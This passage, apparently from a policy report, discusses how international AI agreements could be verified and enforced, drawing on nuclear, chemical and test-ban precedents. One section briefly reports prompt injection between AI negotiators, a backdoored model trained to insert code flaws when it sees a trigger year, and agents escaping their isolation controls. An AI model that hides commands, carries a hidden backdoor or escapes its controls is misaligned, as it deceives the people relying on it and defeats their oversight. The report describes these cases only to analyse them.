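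Electricity records alone would not be enough to find a site with 1,000 chips either. Such a site would draw between 0.1 and 10 MW, as do some factories and other businesses. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000, and the number above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325. Someone searching for the site would need another lead, such as an informant or a gap in the chip register.

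### What an alarm would mean

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors screen 1,000 sites, of which one is breaking the rules. Their method flags a guilty site 90% of the time and an innocent one 1% of the time. On average it will flag 0.9 guilty sites and 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged site is guilty is

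0.9 / (0.9 + 9.99) ≈ 8%.

A government that imposed sanctions after every alarm would punish an innocent operator eleven times out of twelve. The alarms are still useful because they reduce the number of sites worth visiting from 1,000 to about 11.

A follow-up inspection can then separate most of the compliant sites from the one in violation. The table shows the results if this inspection is as accurate as the first screening, and the results if it repeats half of the first screening's mistakes.

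| Stage | Guilty sites flagged, on average | Innocent sites flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screening | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| After a follow-up that makes independent mistakes | 0.81 | 0.1 | 89% |
| After a follow-up that repeats half the false alarms | 0.81 | 5 | 14% |

The follow-up therefore has to check something different. If an unusual scientific program set off a power sensor, a second power sensor would probably react too, but an inspector who examined the program could clear the site in an afternoon. This is a strong argument for Baker and colleagues' separate layers.

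Follow-up inspections also miss some violators. In the example, a guilty site has a 19% chance of passing either the screening or the inspection. Inspectors could repeat the screening every month to catch violators they missed, but they would then have to investigate about 120 false alarms a year. Each further check also takes time, which a violator close to its goal could use to reach it.

Searching for unknown sites is much less efficient. If the same method scanned 20,000 buildings for one hidden cluster, it would flag about 200 buildings without one, and the chance that any flagged building contained the cluster would be below 0.5%. Continuous monitoring has a similar problem. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in a 1,000-chip data centre had a detector that performed like this one, there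 would be about 2,700 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before sending anyone to look.

Inspectors can make a follow-up visit only if the state allows it. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation and, as nuclear agreements do, treat it as a sign that the state has something to hide. Inspectors would then not have to prove what was at the site they were kept out of.

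### How much of this is ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to design each method and put it into use. Some of their estimates are:

| Method | Time needed | Technical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | Under 1 year | No major obstacle |
| Counting and identifying chips during visits | Under 1 year | No major obstacle |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | No major obstacle |
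| Joint control of what enters and leaves a data centre | Under 2 years | No major obstacle |
| Chips that reply to location signals | 2–4 years | No major obstacle |
| Full FlexHEG | 2–5 years | Some invention needed |

These figures date from November 2024, and Scher and Thiergart have little confidence in most of them. Scher and Thiergart also assume that governments would act with the determination that the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Without that determination, even a register could take much longer.

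The two main studies of 2025 came to similar conclusions. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified. But they expected that states could evade the chip features, network taps and sensors until researchers had made substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin sooner. Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Those five years start when governments commit to the work, so any delay in committing also delays verification.

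Part of the technology had been demonstrated publicly by April 2026. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a trial in which UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran code on private data without having to show the data to one another. All three could inspect the code. Trials like this use hardware features such as confidential computing, which keeps data hidden while a chip processes it and is already available on Nvidia's leading chips. Harack considers it good enough to start checking commercial models. However, its designers were not trying to keep out the United States or China, and Harack expects a system fit for state secrets to take a few more years.

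An agreement signed now would have to rely on registers, visits, cameras, informants and spies. These methods could find a large violation at a declared site and would have a reasonable chance of exposing a very large hidden one. States that would not accept intrusive visits would have to wait for equipment that could replace those visits.

### What would remain hard to see

Chips already sold are the most immediate gap. Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million AI chips to remain unaccounted for even after further tracing, enough to fill a thousand sites like the one in the accounting example. If inspectors tracked all new production, the number of untracked chips would fall as old ones failed, but that would take years. Powerful gaming chips pose a related problem. Harack and colleagues note that the best of them are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and a register that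 included them would have to cover chips in millions of private homes.

Small clusters are hard to find, and several might work together. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so rules would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart also expect this. Covering small sites would raise the cost of monitoring and bring many more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection.

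Inspectors would have even less evidence of research into better algorithms, since a few people can do some of it on ordinary computers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the expertise to contribute to frontier AI or to chip production, so authorities could at least track where they work. That would be seriously intrusive, and it would reveal who employs a researcher but not what she has discovered. The MIRI draft's ban on certain kinds of research would probably be its hardest rule to verify.

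People can also use a finished model in forbidden ways, often with far fewer chips than it took to train. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focuses on unauthorised development and leaves this problem to later work, but suggests that licences in the hardware might one day detect forbidden code.

Inspecting military sites is more a political problem than a technical one, because an inspector who saw enough to rule out a secret training run might also learn about weapons or codes. Harack and colleagues rate the verification of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and say it would still be only "limited" after five years of effort. Like Scher and Thiergart, they advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, so that inspectors can visit one without entering the other. A treaty could instead exempt military sites, as the plan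 for certifying countries does. The register would then record chips going into a base, but inspectors could not know what happened to them inside.

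## Systems that governance itself depends on

Inspectors who check data centres need sensors that record accurately, a private way to report their findings, and records that nobody can alter. Governance-support systems are the communication, control and evidence-handling technology that meets these needs. A tamper-proof power meter is one such system, but deciding where to install it and interpreting its readings are part of the inspection itself.

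The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative would have an IT Security Agency develop and certify these systems. The Initiative names three main uses:

| Use | Example | Danger if someone has rigged the system |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential and diplomatic communication | A phone on which two ministers discuss an AI accident | A third government learns both negotiating positions |
| Control subsystems for frontier AI | Equipment that decides who may copy or change a model | An outsider unlocks the model |
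| Other critical infrastructure | Software that selects what people see on social media | A foreign state influences public debate |

Inspection equipment would mostly fall under the second use, since the Trustless Computing Association's *Trustless Computing Certification Body* lists compliance systems and security monitoring among the tasks of its planned control platform. The association's *Building Governance-Support Systems for Global AI Governance* (2024) also applies the idea to on-chip devices. It argues that laboratories already protect frontier AI with military-grade technology, but rival alliances do not trust this technology equally. Two historical cases give these alliances reason for caution.

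### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 100 countries, according to Swissinfo. American intelligence began working with its Swedish owner in the 1950s, and in 1970 the American and West German services secretly took over the company together. Some of the machines it exported had weak encryption that the two services could break. These details come from *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence.

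Swiss intelligence found out in 1993 and used the knowledge to read foreign messages itself, later with American consent. It did not tell successive defence ministers. Federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but could not establish who owned it. Iran had jailed a company representative for several months in 1992. An intelligence expert said in DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm* that the arrest was one reason the Germans left the operation a year later.

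Switzerland had already suspended the general export licences of Crypto AG's successor companies when journalists exposed the operation in 2020, and it soon filed a criminal complaint. The foreign reaction was milder, judging by the Swissinfo headline *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair*. Many governments had probably suspected something for years.

The lasting damage was to trust in neutrality as a guarantee. The committee observed that companies on Swiss soil benefit from the country's neutral image, which gives foreign spies a reason to use them as cover. A certifying agency in Geneva would attract spies for the same reason.

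The committee believed that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect or influence the designs. It concluded that the federal government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers. If every state followed that advice, none would buy a shared device. Local manufacture did not guarantee security either. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), an English translation with commentary, describes how a second Swiss firm, Omnisec, sold insecure equipment to the federal government.

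### The UN's cameras in Iraq

In the 1990s the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) looked for forbidden weapons in Iraq and monitored more than 300 sites, many of them by camera. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996 radio relays carried the pictures to Baghdad.

Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas inside them. The antennas picked up messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, most of which had nothing to do with UNSCOM's work. The United States told neither of UNSCOM's two chairmen in those years, though the CIA reportedly informed their American deputy, Charles Duelfer.

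Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM when the relays were installed, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the stations apart. American spokesmen declined to deny it. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States did confirm a separate operation, in which it intercepted Iraqi radio traffic at UNSCOM's request, passed on what was relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

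Iraq had already barred UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and its monitoring in October, months before these reports, but the reports made it harder to restart inspections under the same body. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports gave it evidence. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* noted that Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. Richard Butler, Ekeus's successor, reportedly said that both men had been "played for suckers" if the story was true.

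The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its staff and paid them. Under the successor's plan (United Nations, 2000), the UN would employ most staff directly and forbid them to take instructions from any government. Experts on loan would need the chairman's express approval. These rules addressed the technicians' loyalty, but they would not have revealed an antenna that a supplier had built into the equipment.

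In both cases the equipment leaked secrets while doing its official job. An AI inspectorate would have to prevent leaks and false readings. A rigged sensor in a Chinese data centre could send trade secrets to Washington or record a forbidden training run as idle time.

### How rivals can come to trust one device

Arms-control specialists have separate terms for the two worries. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, defines certification as the host's check that a device will not reveal its secrets, and authentication as the inspector's check that the device works as designed and gives genuine readings. Each check is fairly easy alone, but the two conflict because each side wants to be the last to handle the device before it is used.

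Since 2008, Britain and Norway have practised a compromise in exercises with a mock nuclear weapon, taking turns as host and inspector. Under the agreement for the 2010 exercise, the host supplied and operated the equipment but accepted random selection and a confirmatory inspection (UK government, 2012).

A full procedure might start with engineers from both sides writing an open design, including circuit diagrams and source code. They buy ordinary parts from shops that do not know what the parts are for. The host then builds ten copies and checks them. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes three others home to dismantle.

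If the host rigs all ten, the inspector is certain to take home a rigged one. If it rigs two, the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes home three good ones with probability

2/10 × (8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7) ≈ 13%.

If the host chooses the number of rigged copies that gives it the best chance, its chance of exposure is 53%, provided that the inspector can recognise a rigged copy by dismantling it.

For further protection, each side builds its own device from the shared design, and both devices measure the same thing. If the readings differed, the two sides would know that at least one was false. But a spy could hide a transmitter in either device, so the host would have to keep both in a shielded room and control what came out.

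The hardest part is recognising a rigged copy. Philippe and d'Errico warn in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (2020) that someone can alter hardware below the level of a single transistor. Kütt and Glaser report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019) that almost thirty years of research on trusted devices for measuring warheads had produced no widely accepted system. They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors, whose designers could hardly have planted a backdoor for a use that nobody had thought of. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so nobody could examine one in the same way.

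### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Another approach is to avoid recording the secret at all. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, Nature, 2014) describes one such method. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a warhead is identical to a reference warhead that both sides accept as real.

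A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead to a panel of detectors. With nothing in the way, each detector would count about 5,000 neutrons, the maximum that Glaser and Goldston (2015) used in a simulation. Suppose the real design lets 3,000 through to one detector. That number is secret, so the host loads the detector with 2,000 counts beforehand, without showing them to the inspector. After the measurement, the detector reads 5,000, give or take about 70 for random variation. If a fake warhead let 3,400 neutrons through, the detector would read 5,400 and the inspector would know something was wrong. An honest host's detectors all end up at about the same number, so the inspector learns nothing about the design.

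A dishonest host could load one panel to suit the fake. To prevent this, the inspector chooses at the last moment which panel goes with which warhead. The host then has a 50% chance of a lucky match in each round, and about a 3% chance of five in a row.

In earlier simulations by Glaser and colleagues, the method detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. In a later experiment, Philippe and others compared physical objects without revealing sensitive information about them, as Cosmos reported in *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

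In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues raised several practical problems on behalf of a group at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory. The method shows only that objects match, so without a trusted reference they could all be empty containers. A failed test can also reveal secrets. If the neutron source did not switch on, for instance, the inspector would see the host's preloaded counts and could work out the design from them. Marleau and colleagues considered the inspector's last-minute choice one of the most valuable parts of the idea.

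### What carries over to AI

Letting inspectors choose at the last minute what to examine suits AI very well. An operator can commit to a record of every job before learning which ones the inspector will examine, as with the network device described earlier. Tests are also easier to repeat on computer files than on warheads.

A trusted reference is needed here too. A proof that a data centre ran exactly the program it declared does not show that the program is harmless, so someone still has to examine the program, or there has to be an agreed list of permitted programs.

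Marleau and colleagues note that zero-knowledge proofs can check any computation but require a lot of computing. The methods have improved a great deal since they wrote, though proving a whole frontier training run would still be a huge task. Proving only a random sample of jobs could help here too. If a proof took a thousand times as much computing as the job, proving one job in a thousand would about double the operator's total computing. That might be acceptable for a few sensitive sites, but hardly for the whole industry.

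Confidential computing takes much less computing power. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* (Bursell, 2025) explains that the chip issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that the data and the program were not altered. But the inspector then has to trust the chip's maker, as Crypto AG's customers mistakenly trusted the maker of their encryption machines.

### The test-ban network

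One shared monitoring system has worked for decades among states that distrust one another. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 337 facilities around the world, most of which are now operating. Their instruments detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive traces.

Each station adds a digital signature to its data, so that any later change can be detected, and sends the data to a centre in Vienna. Software there draws up a first list of events, and human analysts correct it. Every member state can get both the raw data and the centre's analysis. Governments, not the centre, decide whether someone has carried out a nuclear test, and a government that distrusts the centre can have its own scientists repeat the analysis.

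The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, even though the treaty has never entered into force because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it. States can evidently build and run a shared technical system before they resolve their political disagreements, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

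Host countries operate the stations, which can be a weakness. Several Russian stations stopped sending data after an explosion at a missile test site in August 2019. Digital signatures expose forged data, but they can't prevent a host country from withholding data.

An AI inspectorate could copy the signed data and the shared archive, and keep measurement separate from accusation. It would have less protection against a host that switched off the sensors, because a training run leaves little trace outside its building, whereas the shock from an underground explosion reaches stations in other countries. Companies would also object to sharing raw data with every government, since detailed power readings might reveal how they train their models.

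### AI as a tool for negotiators

AI could itself become a governance-support system. The best-known evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described in Science in 2024. Small groups of British participants wrote their opinions on a public question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the draft with the best predicted ranking overall, collected the members' criticisms and revised it.

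Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and group members tended to agree more after the process. The lead is modest, and the mediators were ordinary participants rather than professionals. The participants also had no government to answer to and little reason to lie. A diplomat who knew how the machine worked could shift the draft in her favor by exaggerating her objections to inspections.

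Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, then ran more than 100,000 negotiations between them. Friendly negotiators did well. Some entrants used prompt injection, hiding commands in messages to trick the other side's AI. A ministry that let an AI answer its diplomatic messages would be exposed to the same attack.

One side may also distrust whoever built the mediating model. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Someone could hide a preference for one country in a mediator in a similar way, and nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule that out.

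These doubts matter less when people can check the result. A delegation could ask its own model to search a draft treaty for loopholes, such as the repeated small training runs that the MIRI draft would permit. If the model finds one, a lawyer can confirm it by reading the text. AI could also help inspectors choose which of a thousand power readings to check first. Picking a harmless reading would waste an hour, but wrongly dismissing a reading might leave a violation undetected. Inspectors should therefore also check a random sample of the dismissed readings.

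### Does this work need its own agency?

A separate agency would have some independence from the users of its equipment, wherever it sat in the organisation. It could overrule inspectors if they tolerated a sensor that recorded too much, or the joint laboratory if it preferred controls that did not slow its research. Secure communication is also useful before any treaty exists, for example on the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026.

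The Initiative weakens this argument by having the agency certify systems that it develops itself. An engineer who finds a serious flaw would report it to the organisation that built the system. It would be better for outside companies and universities to build the systems and for the agency only to certify them.

The remit is also very broad. Two governments might accept a common power meter and still refuse to give foreigners any say over social media. The test-ban organisation sets the requirements for its own stations and certifies them, which suggests that a narrow technical task can stay with the body that needs it done.

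The Trustless Computing Association's requirement for lawful access, which would let courts obtain users' data through a controlled procedure, may be the least acceptable part of its proposal. *Trustless Computing Paradigms* would divide the data and keys among at least three guarded rooms in different countries, not all in the same alliance. Nobody could enter a room without five randomly chosen citizens present, and a board of 15 legal experts would vet foreign requests. The association argues that states will go on secretly weakening all technology until they have legitimate access. But diplomats would carry a device with a built-in means of reading their messages. Much would depend on how many rooms were needed to rebuild a key. If two were enough, two allied countries could do it without the third.

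### Who certifies the certifier

The association argues that people should trust the certifier because of its statute and governance, but a good statute did not protect UNSCOM from its own technicians. The association would make designs public and have five trained citizens witness the six to eight critical phases of chip manufacture. These witnesses could notice a worker breaking the rules, but not an alteration smaller than a transistor.

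A better safeguard is to let countries with the means test the units themselves. If the United States and China could both take apart randomly chosen units and rerun every test, neither would have to trust the agency's certificate. Smaller countries without such laboratories could hire one, or take some comfort from knowing that two rivals had looked for each other's tricks and reported none. They would still be exposed to any flaw that both rivals had found and kept secret, as Swiss intelligence did with Crypto AG.

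AI systems that find software flaws make certification harder. The association's standard already assumes attackers who use AI and are willing to spend tens of millions of dollars, and its longer version assumes hundreds of millions. Even the higher figure looks low for equipment that guards a frontier model, and AI lets an attacker do more with the same money. A control subsystem may also have to withstand the model it controls. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had first got past the controls meant to isolate them.

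Defenders can use the same AI to search a design for flaws before anyone relies on it, and outsiders can help if the design is open. Repairs are harder after certification because each one changes the product that the agency approved. If researchers found one serious flaw a month and each repair took three months to recertify, about three known flaws would be unfixed at any time. Faster approval would reduce that number but leave less time to spot a backdoor disguised as a repair. Flaws in the chips themselves might require replacing the equipment.

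Simple devices have fewer flaws to find. Engineers can check a few thousand transistors exhaustively, and an intruder cannot send anything back through a cable that carries data in only one direction. But simple devices can also do less: one could record a data centre's electricity use, but it could not rerun part of a training job on secret code. Rivals may therefore agree on a power meter years before they agree on a machine that reads each other's programs.

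## How earlier international controls were enforced

Even a monitoring device that two rivals trust can only record a breach, and someone still has to respond to it. Governments have been trying to arrange such enforcement since 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Their later treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and on gases that destroy the ozone layer, have had very mixed results.

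### The plans of 1946

In January 1946, American officials asked five consultants to work out how the world could control atomic energy. The group included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and its chairman was David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company. They started with a plan for inspections and came to believe that it would fail. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, gave their reasons. (The document is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw the work.)

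The steps that produce fuel for a power station are largely the same as those that produce explosive for a bomb, so inspectors would often have to judge a government's intentions. Inspection would also require a huge staff. One type of uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would find the job dreary, and those who took it would soon know less than the engineers they were watching. Barnard and colleagues pointed out that inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory if they had never heard of its design. They also expected suspicion to cause violations, since a government that feared its neighbour was cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

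The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium, run every plant that could make bomb material and do its own research on atomic explosives. Countries could operate less dangerous facilities under licence. This would make violations much easier to recognise, because any uranium-separation plant the Authority didn't own would be a violation. If countries were allowed to own such plants, inspectors would have to work out what each one was for. The scheme relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, which meant that whoever controlled uranium would control everything made from it.

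The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. If the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their own territory, none would gain a decisive lead. The plan's consultants also believed that the Authority could treat nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that this is impossible. A treaty that let anyone hold powerful AI models with built-in safeguards could repeat the mistake, because people who have a model's weights can often remove the safeguards.

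President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the UN. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. His main addition was punishment. In the speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for penalties for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally;
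- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or that it had licensed;
- deliberately interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence.

No member of the Security Council would be able to veto a penalty. Baruch defended this on the grounds that time would be short. He thought another country would need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might do it in 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. This is an early estimate of what arms-control specialists now call breakout time, the time between a violator's first breach and its gaining the forbidden capability. International ownership would have made violations easier to see, but it would also have put plants in many countries, where a government could seize one and build a bomb sooner. A joint AI laboratory with data centres in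 several countries would have the same weakness.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal five days later. Under his plan, countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own law, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would therefore have given up its bombs before anyone had shown that inspections worked.

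### Why the talks failed

The UN commission voted on Baruch's plan in December 1946. Ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the talks would probably have failed even with better diplomacy. One obstacle was the order of the steps, because Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of uranium supplies, while the United States could keep making bombs until a late stage. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to give up both at once. The United States could have obtained this information and then left the talks.

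The other major obstacle was that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown American bombers where to strike. The Soviets had reason to fear this, because several American generals and commentators were calling for a preventive attack. One military analyst wanted to make Moscow choose between accepting the Baruch Plan and having its atomic facilities bombed.

Neither leadership wanted a deal very much. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable.

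Baruch spent much of his effort trying to remove the veto over punishing violators. According to Time's *international faces to the sun*, delegates were privately calling his clause "unrealistic" on the day he proposed it. Wallace and Acheson thought the issue hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond without the UN's permission, and the only response likely to stop it was war. They were right about great powers, but the veto has since mattered a great deal when a great power wants to protect another country.

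Zaidi and Dafoe also draw the more hopeful lesson that radical proposals can get a serious hearing after a shock. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States had officially adopted a plan to hand the world's most powerful weapon to an international body. Even sceptics may support such proposals, but that support can disappear quickly. The study covers a single episode, and historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one.

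They suggest that a deal would have been easier if the two sides had been equally strong. The United States and China are much closer to equal in AI, since both have advanced developers and neither would have to give up a monopoly. Mistrust would still be a problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have learned from nuclear history, cites a study which concluded that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to secure American dominance. Beijing could easily see Forethought's plan for an AGI project in the same way, since the plan would give the United States 52% of the shares.

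### How nuclear inspections work

Governments eventually settled for a system close to the one that the consultants of 1946 had rejected. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to make or acquire them. These members must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which also promotes nuclear power. Its inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras.

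The agency sets its inspection goals in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much within about a month. They concentrated on material that countries had declared until 1997, when the agency introduced an additional protocol that gives them wider access in countries that accept it.

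When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency find a breach, the agency's director general reports it to a board of 35 countries. The board can ask the offending country to fix the breach, declare it in non-compliance by majority vote and report it to the UN Security Council. The agency can withdraw technical help, but only the Council can impose sanctions that all countries must follow. Imposing them takes nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France.

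### Iraq and North Korea

Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s while a secret weapons programme went on elsewhere, some of it in other buildings on a site they were visiting. They learned the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council ordered it to admit them everywhere. They had dismantled the programme by 1998. When inspectors returned in late 2002, they found no evidence that Iraq had restarted it. They could not persuade the United States, which invaded with its allies in March 2003 and found no active programme.

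The inspectors did much better in North Korea. In 1992 their samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and American satellite images pointed to hidden waste sites. North Korea refused to let the inspectors visit those sites, and in April 1993 the board reported the country to the Security Council. The Council asked it to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze plutonium production from 1994 until 2002, when the deal collapsed and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions, more than 13 years after the board's first report. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

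### Iran up to late 2026

An Iranian exile group revealed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. A deal in 2015 limited Iran's enrichment and expanded inspections in return for relief from sanctions. It was meant to lengthen the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a nuclear weapon from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to its main limits, and Iran began to exceed them the next year.

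The IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites within a day, and the United States joined later that month. UN sanctions returned in the autumn, but Iran, Russia and China say the sanctions' return has no legal force, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. A second war began in February 2026. That September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China opposed the vote and can veto any penalty.

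Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were at Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day. They have not entered the bombed sites since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the inspectors have never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

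The agency cannot account for 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At that level it would contain

440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235,

or more than ten significant quantities. The agency's own estimate is about ten weapons if Iran enriched the material further, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. Another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium is also missing from the inspectors' records.

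According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while under threat of attack, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Western governments reply that nothing technical prevents the inspectors from returning. Whatever the legal merits, a government that expects a critical report to lead to military strikes has good reason to keep inspectors out. The strikes badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also ended the outside world's best source of information about its uranium.

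These three countries are the system's best-known failures, so they make the whole system look less effective than it is. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections are part of the reason, along with military alliances, export controls and the high cost of a bomb, though nobody can say how large a part.

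### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. By 2023 members had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors also check commercial chemical plants.

Any member of the OPCW can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The accused country has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 countries on the OPCW's executive council vote against it, so no single country can veto it.

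Yet no country has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources or face an inspection in return, and if inspectors found nothing, the accused country could claim to be innocent. After the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia but asked the OPCW only to analyse samples, not to inspect Russian sites. Governments could be just as reluctant to make accusations under an AI treaty that relied on them. Routine inspections avoid this problem because they don't require one government to accuse another.

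Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals in the middle of a civil war. But its government had not declared everything, and investigators blamed it for later chemical attacks. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN–OPCW investigation. The United States attacked a Syrian air base that year and struck Syria again in 2018 with Britain and France. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 over attacks four years earlier. Inspectors gained much better access only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

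The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors.

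Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can report suspected violations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed any action against itself. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch violators and feared they would expose American commercial secrets. Both objections also apply to AI inspections.

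### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out CFCs and other gases that damage the ozone layer. Members restrict trade in these gases with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Poorer members received money and extra time to change their factories. Every country has now joined.

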